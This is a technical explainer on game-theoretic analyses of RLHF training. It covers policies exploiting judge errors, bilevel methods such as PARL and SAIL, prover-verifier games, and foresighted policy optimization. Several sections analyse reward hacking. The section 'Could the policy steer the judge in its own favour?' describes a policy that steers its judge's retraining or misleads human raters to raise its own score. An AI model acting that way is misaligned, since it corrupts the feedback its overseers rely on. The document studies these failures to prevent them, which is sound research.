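The judge can also move first without losing anything if it randomises. When it checks for each exploit half the time, both exploits score 0.5 on average, and honesty is again the policy's best response. This works only if the policy can't learn which exploit the judge is checking for. If a developer picks one exploit at random and then trains the policy for thousands of steps against a judge that checks only for that one, the policy will find the other. The judge has to redraw throughout training, or give both exploits their average score.

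If honesty scores only 0.4, the judge can no longer make it the policy's best choice by randomising. An even split gives both exploits an average score of 0.5, and an uneven one gives one of them a higher score. Making the policy move first doesn't help either, because a language model can randomise too. By using each exploit half the time, it averages 0.5 whatever the judge watches for. This is an instance of John von Neumann's minimax theorem: in a zero-sum game with finitely many choices, the order of play doesn't affect the score if both players can randomise.

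The judge does worse as the number of exploits grows. If there are $n$ exploits and the judge checks for one at random, each scores $1-1/n$ on average. With ten exploits, an honest answer has to score at least 0.9 to do as well.

What the second player can see also matters. A judge that read the answer before deciding what to check would catch every exploit, and the policy would be honest even at 0.4. In the game between two policies in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, the follower has this advantage because it sees the leader's actual answer, not just the distribution it was drawn from. A reward model also reads the answer, but its earlier training determines which faults it can recognise.

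### A judge that trains for accuracy

Developers usually train a judge to be accurate, not to keep scores low. The game is then general-sum, and the order can matter even when both players randomise. Let $L(\theta,\pi)$ be the judge's loss on human comparisons of the policy's answers, and $J(\pi,\theta)$ the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. A judge that leads minimises $L(\theta,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's best response to it, as in the earlier example of a bilevel problem. If the policy leads, the problem is

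$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\theta_\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_\pi\in\arg\min_\theta L(\theta,\pi).$$

A small example shows how much the two solutions can differ. A prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and people prefer the good one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a true score gap of 2. The reference policy writes each answer half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. If the judge sets the gap at $g$, the policy's best response is to write the good answer with probability $\sigma(g)$.

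If the policy leads and sometimes writes each answer, the judge minimises its loss by setting $g=2$. The policy can't change that choice, so it writes the good answer 88% of the time.

Now suppose the judge leads, and people compare pairs of answers drawn from the policy. If both answers in a pair are the same, the judge's loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69, whatever $g$ is. If they differ, its loss at the true gap is only 0.37. The judge therefore does better when the policy often writes both answers, and it can make this happen by understating the gap. Its average loss falls from 0.62 at $g=2$ to 0.59 at $g\approx1.1$, where the policy writes the good answer only 75% of the time. With a weaker KL penalty, understating the gap causes a larger drop in how often the policy writes the good answer. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy would write it practically every time under a truthful judge, but only 82% of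 the time under the leading judge.

If the developer rewarded the leading judge for the quality of the policy's answers, the judge would instead exaggerate the gap to overcome the KL penalty. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* treats this kind of reward design as a Stackelberg game. It argues that the KL penalty can make a policy inherit its starting model's biases, and that amplifying the rewards for preferred answers counteracts this but increases the risk of reward hacking. In both cases, a judge that leads has no reason to report people's preferences accurately.

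### Choosing a reward by the behaviour it produces

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) has the judge move first. At the upper level, a designer chooses the parameters of a reward function (the judge) to maximise a measure of how well the resulting policy behaves, plus an optional term for the reward function. At the lower level, a policy trains to maximise that reward. With human feedback, the designer's measure is how well the judge predicts people's choices between the trained policy's trajectories (records of what it did). This is the leading judge's objective in the two-answer example, except that *PARL* has no KL penalty on the policy.

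The difficulty is working out how a change in the judge would change the trained policy. Let $w$ be the policy's parameters and $w^*(\theta)$ their best response to a judge with parameters $\theta$. At a best response the policy's gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero as $\theta$ changes. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-\big[\nabla^2_{ww}J\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{w\theta}J.$$

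The matrix in brackets has an entry for every pair of policy parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, takes several policy-gradient steps to approximate the policy's best response, then one judge step that includes the derivative of that response with respect to the judge's parameters. They prove that the judge's average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ judge steps. The algorithm therefore approaches a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

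The proof assumes exact first and second derivatives, although real training only estimates them from samples. It also assumes that each judge has a single best-response policy and that the policy's objective is curved in every direction. A language model's usual output layer violates the curvature assumption. Adding the same constant to the raw scores of all tokens doesn't change their probabilities, so the objective is flat in that direction.

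Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. In place of a human judge, a program chose trajectories according to the true reward, with some human-like mistakes. A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods, and its policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. On the door task, A-PARL's policy could already open the door at a point in training when the policy from PEBBLE, an earlier method, was still stuck.

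PEBBLE also retrains its judge on the policy's new behaviour, but it ignores the judge's influence on that behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues say this gives the judge the wrong objective. In the two-answer example, though, ignoring the influence still leads to the correct gap, because the judge can represent people's preferences exactly. A-PARL's advantage may come from using judges that can't represent preferences exactly, or from more varied trajectories that make early comparisons more informative. The robot experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

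### Two ways around the nested problem

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid second derivatives by allowing the policy to fall short of its best response and charging for the shortfall. In the judge-first problem, their method minimises

$$L(\theta,\pi)+\lambda\Big(\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\theta)-J(\pi,\theta)\Big)$$

over the judge and the policy together. With the usual KL penalty, the expression in parentheses equals $\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so the charge grows as the policy moves away from its best response.

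The gradient of this penalty needs only first derivatives. A small change in $\theta$ also changes the best policy $\pi'$, but the change in $\pi'$ has no first-order effect on the maximum because $\pi'$ is already optimal. The algorithm still needs an inner loop to find an approximate best response.

Shen and colleagues prove that solutions to the penalised problem approximate solutions to the original one, and that their algorithm converges. To keep the policy's shortfall below $\delta$, the weight $\lambda$ must be of order $1/\delta$. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $\lambda/\varepsilon$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so making the shortfall ten times smaller takes about ten times as many steps. They also propose a penalty based on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that follow it. With that penalty,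 $\lambda$ has to grow only as $1/\sqrt\delta$.

Shen and colleagues describe PARL as needing a strongly convex lower-level problem, but PARL states a weaker condition, under which the policy's gradient can be small only near an optimum. Even this condition may be too strong, since they point out that nobody has shown such a condition to hold with the same constant throughout a reinforcement-learning problem. Their own theory covers finite sets of states and actions, which technically includes language generation, although every possible partial answer is a separate state. They tested their algorithm in simulations of games, learning from human feedback and incentive design.

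Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, remove the lower level entirely. They start from the judge-first problem with a KL penalty, for which the exponential formula gives the policy's exact best response. As in DPO, they use the formula in reverse to express the judge through the policy, which leaves a single objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x,\;(y_w,y_l)\sim\pi}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

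This is the DPO objective, except that the policy being trained also writes the answers. Its gradient is the ordinary DPO gradient on the sampled pairs plus a term that changes which pairs the policy writes, favouring pairs that are easy to tell apart. Ding and colleagues regard this second term as useful exploration. But the reduction is exact, so the objective's optimum in the two-answer example is still a policy that writes the bad answer a quarter of the time.

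Ding and colleagues mix the new objective with ordinary DPO in three ways. In SAIL-DDP, the policy relabels some of the dataset's answers. In SAIL-DPP, the policy writes and labels new answers. In SAIL-DPR, the policy writes new answers and a separate reward model labels them. The table shows how often a language model judged each policy's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers. They measured the extra training time on a smaller model with half a billion parameters.

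| Training | Extra time | Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | Llama-3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| SAIL-DDP | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| SAIL-DPP | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| SAIL-DPR | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

The two versions that generate new answers did clearly better than DPO, but they had both fresh data and the extra gradient. Ding and colleagues didn't use an iterative form of DPO as a main baseline because of the resources it requires, so the results don't show how much the bilevel part contributes. On the small model, the best weight for the extra gradient was only 0.2 or 0.3, whereas the exact gradient would weight both parts equally. For SAIL-DPP, weights above 0.4 could make training unstable.

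SAIL-DDP's weaker results may reflect a problem with self-labelling. When the policy labels a pair by its own implied preferences, it can improve this part of its objective just by becoming more confident. On the small model, SAIL-DDP widened the gap between the policy's implied scores for preferred and rejected answers far more than the other versions did but raised the win rate least.

### Letting the policy lead

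Ordinary iterative training looks more like a game in which the policy leads, because the judge retrains on whatever the policy generates. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), STA-RLHF, by Makar-Limanov and colleagues (2024), uses this order. The language model leads, the reward model follows, and the method searches for a Stackelberg equilibrium by nested optimisation. Two other methods also put the policy first, but SPAC, by Ji and colleagues, trains it against a pessimistic critic, and SGPO, by Xu and colleagues, trains it against a worst-case distribution of preferences.

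Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) formalise the same policy-first problem in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They consider this order natural when the judge trains nearly to convergence between policy updates. They assume a strongly convex judge loss, which guarantees a unique best response. The Bradley–Terry loss alone isn't strongly convex, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, so their framework adds a regularising term. They describe STA-RLHF's nested gradients as heuristic. A full solution would also include the steering term, the part of the policy's gradient that comes from its effect on the retrained judge.

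Robotics researchers have compared the two orders in more depth. In model-based reinforcement learning, a policy trains inside a learned model that predicts how the environment responds to actions. The policy can exploit errors in the model, much as a language model exploits a judge. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) treats the interaction between policy and model as a general-sum game. The policy maximises its reward in the learned model, while the model minimises its prediction error on the situations the policy encounters in the real environment.

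The follower should learn fast and the leader slowly, whichever player leads. With the policy as leader, the algorithm first fits the model closely to data from the current policy, then changes the policy a little. With the model as leader, the policy trains extensively in the current model, which changes slowly and draws on data from many earlier policies. Rajeswaran and colleagues show that earlier methods were approaching this same game, with the policy as leader in those that limited policy changes and the model as leader in those that accumulated data.

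They also tried giving neither player the lead. Learning was slow when both players took single gradient steps at the same time, and it could become unstable when both jumped to their best responses, because a large change in the policy led to situations missing from the model's training data. The leader–follower algorithms used fewer samples than earlier methods and worked on tasks as complex as controlling a robotic hand.

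These algorithms leave out the derivative of the follower's response, which keeps the computation manageable but removes much of the difference between the two orders. Training converges when the follower is at its best response and the leader can't improve with the follower held fixed. Those are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, at least locally, and they are the same whichever player is slower. In the two-answer example, both orders give a gap of 2 when this derivative is left out. The order still affects how quickly and steadily training converges, and may affect which equilibrium it reaches if there are several.

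### Why a verifier should commit first

When the policy's job is to supply evidence, the order of moves can determine whether the judge learns anything from it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, study yes-or-no questions. A verifier tries to give the correct answer, and a prover sends it a message that always argues for "yes". The aim is a verifier that the prover can convince exactly when the answer is "yes". Anil and colleagues assume that at least one available verifier has this property.

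One study compared eight versions of a prover-verifier game, varying who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the question. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if it has the desired property. A verifier with an unreliable rule could do better by switching to a reliable one, because the prover would respond by sending valid proofs.

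If the prover commits first, it does best to send messages that carry no information. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes", and the prover's loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Such messages leave $p$ at ½, for a loss of 0.69. Messages that let the verifier put 90% on the correct answer would raise the average loss to 1.20, because the loss would be 0.11 when the answer is "yes" and 2.30 when it is "no".

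If both players choose their strategies simultaneously, before seeing the question, a reliable protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores every message. Neither player can get from the useless equilibrium to a working protocol by changing only its own strategy. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose one that always outputs the correct answer to that question, and so never learn a general way of checking.

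This result assumes correct labels, so it doesn't show how to train a judge of reflective approval without them. But it does show a danger in letting the policy lead when the judge relies on the policy's explanations. That danger didn't arise in the two-exploit game because the policy had no useful information to give the judge.

Anil and colleagues also trained real networks on simple tasks. In one, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign. If there was none, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, which the verifier rejected. The verifier stayed reliable even after the researchers froze it and optimised the messages directly to fool it.

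### Systems that update both

A training schedule approximates a Stackelberg game only if the follower comes close to its best response between the leader's steps. *Cooper* (2025) doesn't appear to meet this condition, because it tunes both the policy and the reward model within a single training step, beginning with a GRPO update of the policy. This is closer to simultaneous play than to a game in which either one leads. Updating first within a step doesn't make the policy a leader, because its update treats the reward model as fixed.

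At the other extreme, adversarial preference optimization moves both players far towards their best responses in each round, much as in the version that Rajeswaran and colleagues found could be unstable. A developer who wanted the policy to lead would keep its updates small and refit the judge after each one. To make the judge lead, the developer would train the policy for a long time between small changes to the judge, which takes more compute when the policy is the larger model.

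*Cooper* is partly protected against the useless equilibrium in Anil and colleagues' simultaneous game. Its reward model receives a reference answer along with the policy's answer, so it can learn to recognise a correct answer even if the policy's explanation is uninformative.

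## What does a policy miss by ignoring its effect on the judge's retraining?

When a developer retrains a judge on the policy's latest answers, the policy's behaviour helps determine the next judge. An ordinary policy update ignores this effect because it treats the current judge as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues derive the part of the gradient that this update leaves out, argue that omitting it causes a particular kind of failure, and propose a way to prevent it.

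### A judge with one parameter

Suppose we describe an answer by a single number $y$, such as its level of detail. The answer's true utility is $2y-y^2$, which rises until $y=1$ and then falls. The judge scores the answer as $\phi y$, where the slope $\phi$ is its only adjustable parameter. The policy's objective is this score minus $0.05y^2$, which plays the role of the KL penalty.

After each small change in the policy, the developer refits the judge so that its score for the policy's answer equals the true utility. This requires $\phi y=2y-y^2$, or $\phi=2-y$.

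An ordinary policy update takes $\phi$ as given and follows the gradient $\phi-0.1y$. The policy stops moving when this is zero. Substituting $\phi=2-y$ gives $2-1.1y=0$, so $y=1.82$. A policy that foresees the refit makes the substitution before optimising. It maximises

$$(2-y)\,y-0.05y^2=2y-1.05y^2,$$

which gives $y=0.95$.

| | Ignores the refit | Foresees the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's answer | 1.82 | 0.95 |
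| Judge's score for it | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| True utility | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Judge's slope | 0.18 | 1.05 |
| True slope at that answer | −1.64 | 0.10 |

If the ordinary policy starts at a low $y$, its answers improve at first. They are best at $y=1$, but the judge's slope there is 1 and the cost's slope is only 0.1, so the policy keeps increasing $y$. At $y=1.82$ the judge scores the policy's answer correctly, so testing the judge on the policy's current answers would reveal no error, even though the judge's slope there has the wrong sign.

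The judge's slope is also wrong at 0.95. The foresighted policy stops there because it accounts for the fall in slope that going further would cause.

### The steering term

The general derivation uses the chain rule. Let $w$ be the policy's parameters and $\theta$ the judge's, with $J(w,\theta)$ the policy's objective and $L(w,\theta)$ the judge's loss. If the judge always retrains to its best response $\theta^*(w)$, the policy's payoff is $F(w)=J(w,\theta^*(w))$, and its gradient is

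$$\nabla F=\nabla_w J+\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{dw}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta J.$$

The term $\nabla_w J$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The rest is the steering term, which multiplies the policy's effect on the judge by the judge's effect on the policy's payoff. In the example, raising $y$ by one unit lowers $\phi$ by one, and raising $\phi$ by one raises the score by $y$, so the steering term is $-y$. At $y=1.82$ the ordinary gradient is zero, so the full gradient equals the steering term, −1.82.

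Gauthier and colleagues find the judge's response by the same reasoning as *PARL*, with the players' roles reversed:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dw}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta w}L,$$

where $H=\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the judge's loss. Their assumption that this loss is strongly convex guarantees that $H$ has an inverse.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of influence functions, a tool from statistics. An influence function gives the change in a model's fitted parameters when one training example receives slightly more weight. For an answer $y$ with loss $\ell$, it is

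$$I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta^*).$$

The gradient of $\ell$ measures how the example's loss changes with the parameters, and $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how sharply the rest of the loss curves as they move.

Let $g$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ over the policy's answers. This is the direction in which a change to the judge would raise the policy's average score fastest. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the full gradient is an ordinary policy gradient, with the usual KL penalty, on the reward

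$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\theta^*}(x,y)+g^\top I(x,y).$$

The added term measures how much the policy's average score would change if the judge retrained with a little more weight on this answer.

Suppose the policy in the example is at 1.82 and could move to 1.7 or 1.9. The judge scores these answers 0.31 and 0.35, so an ordinary update moves the policy up towards 1.9. But the true utilities are 0.51 and 0.19. Retraining the judge on 1.7 would raise $\phi$, and retraining it on 1.9 would lower it. Including these effects changes the rewards to 0.50 and 0.18, so the policy moves down towards 1.7 instead.

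### When the judge is a pure opponent

In a zero-sum game, the judge minimises the policy's payoff, so $L=J$. If the judge's best response is in the interior of its allowed range, the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is zero there. The steering term is therefore also zero, however strongly the judge reacts to the policy. This is a case of Danskin's theorem, which gives the derivative of a minimum or maximum.

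*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about image generators. Its method updates the generator using a gradient that accounts for the discriminator's next few training steps. This doesn't change the gradient if the discriminator is already fully trained, but in practice it rarely is, and accounting for those steps can then help a good deal. On images with 1,000 possible combinations of digits, a generator trained against a discriminator a quarter of its size produced about 31 combinations without this method and 327 when the method accounted for ten steps.

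A judge that retrains for accuracy has a different objective. At its best response, the gradient of its own loss with respect to its parameters is zero, but the gradient of the policy's score usually isn't. Ignoring a fully retrained judge's response is therefore a problem of general-sum games. The steering term is also why Ji and colleagues' general-sum game has a different exact solution for answers X and Y than Liu and colleagues' zero-sum game.

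### What alignment collapse means

Gauthier and colleagues say that iterative training fails to reach the policy-first Stackelberg equilibrium because it omits the steering term, and they call this failure "alignment collapse." In their account, the policy exploits the judge's errors by producing answers that the judge overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. They also describe a chase in which the policy has moved to new overrated answers by the time retraining corrects the judge's scores for the old ones.

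In the one-parameter example, training collapses in the sense that it misses the equilibrium, but retraining doesn't reinforce an inflated score. Each round of retraining corrects the judge's score but leaves its slope wrong. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the same can happen with a linear judge that has many parameters. In their setup, true utility has a single peak, the policy best-responds to the judge in each round, and the judge takes a small gradient step to reduce its squared error. Under conditions on the step size and the shape of the utility, the policy never leaves the line set by the judge's initial weights, and it settles beyond the best point on that line. If the judge has no weight decay (which pulls its parameters towards zero), its score for the final answer is exactly right.

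How often this happens depends on the judge's capacity. Suppose the judge in the example could also fit a constant, so that it scored answers $a+\phi y$, and the policy's answers varied slightly around their average. The judge could then match both the level and the slope of true utility near those answers, and an ordinary policy would stop at 0.95 without anticipating the judge's retraining.

Simulations by Gauthier and colleagues show a similar dependence. Answers were points in ten dimensions, and the judge was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. The ordinary policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away. With 256 units per layer, this drift largely disappeared. Keeping all past training data also let the ordinary policy approach the best answer, though increasing the store of recent answers from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help. More data alone wouldn't help the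 one-parameter judge, because earlier answers with a lower $y$ would raise its slope and send the policy further past the peak.

Experiments with language models also suggest that ordinary retraining often works reasonably well. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of it with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. The best procedure retrained the judge on the comparisons from every round and restarted the policy from its original state. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

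Restarting the policy interrupts the feedback loop that is supposed to cause collapse. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. This setup is closer to the process Gauthier and colleagues describe, but the cause may be different. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy becoming less random, which left it less able to find better answers.

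Another remedy changes the judge's training without making the policy account for its effect on that training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the fact that a judge with limited capacity can't fit all answers equally well, so the best fit to the old policy's answers generally isn't the best fit to the new policy's, even with unlimited data. The remedy gives more weight to existing comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. In the one-parameter example, a perfect correction would produce the judge $\phi=2-y$ without new labels, but an ordinary policy would still end up at 1.82.

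### Restoring the missing term

Foresighted policy optimization (FPO), the method of Gauthier and colleagues, adds $\gamma$ times a steering correction to the policy's reward. It has three forms.

The exact form uses $g^\top I(x,y)$, and with $\gamma=1$ it restores the full gradient. It is impractical for a large judge because it requires the inverse of $H$. It also requires the judge's error on each candidate answer, which can't be computed without the answer's true utility.

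The relaxed form replaces $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix and $g$ with the gradient of the answer's own score. If the judge trains with squared error against the true utility $U$, the correction becomes

$$-\big(r_\theta(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

A policy that ignores its effect on the judge's retraining misses a correction to its reward. This correction estimates how training the judge on an answer would change that answer's score. It lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones, but it still uses the true utility.

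The lookahead form avoids this by comparing the judge's scores before and after its latest update:

$$r_{\theta_t}(x,y)-r_{\theta_{t-1}}(x,y).$$

Training the judge on an overrated answer lowers the answer's score, so a falling score suggests that the judge had overrated it. For judges trained on comparisons, Gauthier and colleagues adapt both forms by replacing the error in the score with the judge's overconfidence, which is the probability it gives to one answer beating another minus the true probability.

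The relaxed form gives the policy information about the true utility $U$, as well as foresight about the judge's retraining. With $k=\gamma\|\nabla_\theta r_\theta\|^2$, the judge's score plus the correction is $(1-k)\,r_\theta+k\,U$, a mixture of the judge's score and the true utility when $k$ is between 0 and 1. In the one-parameter example with $\gamma=1$, the policy settles at $y=0.98$, with a utility above 0.99. But a developer who knew the true utility of every candidate could train the policy on it directly.

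The lookahead form has the opposite weakness. Once the policy and the judge stop changing, the judge's scores stop changing too, and the correction is zero for every answer, so the ordinary policy's resting point of 1.82 is still a resting point. The correction slows the approach to that point by reducing the policy's incentive to raise $y$ while $\phi$ is falling. This could still help in a training run that ends before it settles.

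All three forms assume that the judge's loss has a unique minimum, which may not hold. In the neural-network simulation, Gauthier and colleagues checked the loss at 81 points during training and found that it was not convex at any of them. Corrections with and without $H^{-1}$ still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. This supports replacing $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, but it doesn't show that either correction matches how the judge would actually respond, because both rely on that assumption.

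### The test with a language model

Gauthier and colleagues tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The judge was a smaller model, and they trained only its last layer. They used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the oracle, whose preferences they treated as true.

For each of 500 prompts, the policy generated eight answers of at most 32 tokens. The ordinary method selected the answer with the highest score from the judge. The two FPO versions first added a correction to each score, the relaxed correction in one version and the lookahead correction in the other, and then selected the answer with the highest total. The policy then trained on the selected answer, and the judge trained on the oracle's preference between that answer and one the oracle had generated.

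The researchers then had the trained policies answer the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being told which policy had written them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
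| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is hard to attribute to foresight alone, because relaxed FPO used the oracle's preferences for all eight candidates, while ordinary training used them only to train the judge on the selected answer. A policy that simply chose the candidate the oracle preferred might have done as well or better.

The oracle measured an answer's quality by how probable its tokens were under the frozen starting model, which isn't a measure of truthfulness. Relaxed FPO therefore favoured answers that the starting model might have written. The selection rule had no explicit KL penalty that would have pushed ordinary training towards such answers too. The relaxed policy may have won partly because it stayed closer to the starting model. Measuring how far all three policies moved from that model would help to test this.

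Some of the relaxed policy's wins may also come from declining to answer. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the ordinary policy answered about 2%, while the relaxed policy replied that it couldn't provide that information. Qwen was instructed to penalise confident falsehoods, which favours a refusal over a wrong answer. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so general ability barely changed.

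Lookahead FPO is the fairer test because it selected answers without consulting the oracle. It correctly estimated whether the judge was overconfident or underconfident for 93% of candidates, and the correction changed the selected answer in 45% of iterations. Its advantage on TruthfulQA was small. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided $p$-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test gives about 0.06. Neither $p$-value accounts for variation between training runs, and all the runs used the same random seed.

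Training only the last layer brought the experiment closer to the theory in one respect, because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in those weights. But it also limited the judge's capacity, and the simulations produced the most collapse when capacity was limited. FPO may be less necessary when the judge retrains all its layers. The theory also assumes that the judge trains nearly to convergence between policy updates, but in the experiment both models took one step for every four prompts.

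### Could the policy steer the judge in its own favour?

The steering term rewards any influence on the judge that raises the policy's score. Gauthier and colleagues describe a foresighted policy as self-correcting, but they also note that an answer earns a bonus for pushing the judge towards overrating it. Which effect matters more depends on how the judge learns.

Suppose the judge minimises squared error against true utility and can freely adjust a constant in its scores. At its best response, its average error on the policy's answers is zero, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the loss. The policy's average score then equals its average true utility, so

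$$F(w)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_w}\big[U(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[D_{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\big].$$

A foresighted policy can't gain by making this judge overrate it on average. It does best by maximising true utility minus the KL penalty.

Comparisons don't provide the same protection, because they show only differences in utility. In the one-parameter example, suppose the developer always compares the policy's answer with the best possible answer, $y=1$. The judge fits the true difference between the two, so $\phi=1-y$. The policy still receives the score $\phi y$ and incurs the same penalty.

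| | Ignores the refit | Foresees the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's answer | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| True utility | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Judge's slope | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Judge's score | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Here, a policy that accounts for its effect on the judge's retraining gives a worse answer. It writes an answer well below the reference, which makes the retrained judge's slope steeper and triples the policy's own score. The judge still correctly ranks the reference answer higher, but the policy's objective doesn't include the reference answer's score.

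The developer can fix this by rewarding the policy for its score minus the reference answer's score, $\phi(y-1)$. At the judge's best response, this difference equals the true difference in utility, and a foresighted policy returns to $y=0.95$. An ordinary policy's update wouldn't change, because the policy treats the reference answer's score as a constant. The pairwise version of exact FPO uses the policy's own score, so it lacks this safeguard.

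Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this kind of incentive more generally. They call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect to learn. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother would recommend banking and the father medicine. The child asks the mother because banking offers easier rewards. Armstrong and colleagues show that when the process is riggable, an agent may accept a lower reward under every reward function it is learning about to influence which one it learns.

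The foresighted policy in the last table does much the same. Under either judge in that table, an answer at 0.91 would earn more than one at 0.48, after subtracting the cost. The policy chooses 0.48 because its answer determines which judge scores it.

Armstrong and colleagues would prefer a process in which the agent can only learn about the right reward function, not change it. Retraining on human judgments doesn't meet this standard if the policy can mislead the people who make them. Even the judge with a free constant would then match their approval rather than true utility, so a policy that plans ahead would gain from persuading them. Training the judge only on comparisons collected in advance prevents the policy from steering it, but the judge then can't correct errors that the policy finds later.

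## Do the equilibria exist, and is the policy good at them?

Training a judge and a policy against each other is meant to reach an equilibrium, which helps only if one exists and the policy gives good answers there. If the policy can be any answer distribution and the judge any bounded reward function, a classical theorem guarantees a saddle point. Neural networks can't represent every such distribution and function, and some adversarial games between networks have no Nash equilibrium. When an equilibrium exists, the quality of its policy depends on the data that constrain the judge.

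### Why the idealised game has a saddle point

For one prompt with finitely many possible answers, the payoff in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* is

$$U(\pi,r)=\sum_y\big(\pi(y)-gold(y)\big)\,r(y).$$

The policy chooses the probabilities $\pi(y)$ and the judge chooses the scores $r(y)$. A theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958 implies that

$$\max_\pi\min_r U(\pi,r)=\min_r\max_\pi U(\pi,r)$$

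if the payoff is continuous, concave in the policy's choice and convex in the judge's, and if each player's set of choices is convex, closed and bounded. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

$U$ is linear in the policy when the judge is fixed, and linear in the judge when the policy is fixed. A linear function is both concave and convex, so the payoff meets the conditions. The KL divergence from a fixed reference is a convex function of the policy, so any mixture of two policies within the KL limit is also within it, which makes the set of permitted policies convex. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the scores, so averaging two judges that fit the human comparisons well enough gives another that does.

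The scores also have to be bounded. Only differences between scores matter, so the designer can fix one answer's score at zero. The limit on the judge's fit bounds the gap between two answers' scores only when people's recorded choices between them differ. If everyone chose the same answer, or if nobody compared an answer with any other, the designer has to cap the scores directly.

Now let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the best worst-case payoff, and $r^*$ the judge that keeps the policy's best payoff lowest. By definition,

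$$\min_r U(\pi^*,r)\;\le\;U(\pi^*,r^*)\;\le\;\max_\pi U(\pi,r^*).$$

Sion's theorem makes the two ends equal, so all three quantities are equal. Neither player can then gain by changing its strategy alone, which makes the pair a saddle point.

With a KL penalty, the policy's payoff is strictly concave and its equilibrium choice is unique. Suppose $(\pi_1,r_1)$ and $(\pi_2,r_2)$ are both saddle points. Because the game is zero-sum, $(\pi_1,r_2)$ is also a saddle point, so $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are both best responses to $r_2$. The exponential formula gives only one best response to $r_2$, so $\pi_1=\pi_2$.

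This argument doesn't apply to the judge, because its payoff is linear in its scores. In the earlier example, one judge scores long answers 1 and short answers 0, and the other does the reverse. Suppose the reference policy writes long answers 80% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. At equilibrium the policy writes long answers half the time, so every weighted average of the two judges gives it an expected score of ½. But only the average that scores long answers 0.15 and short answers 0.85 keeps the policy there, because it offsets the reference policy's tendency to write long answers.

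In general, the policy's formula determines the equilibrium judge's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and only for answers that the reference policy can write. It may leave the scores for other answers undetermined, and many sets of network weights can produce the same scores.

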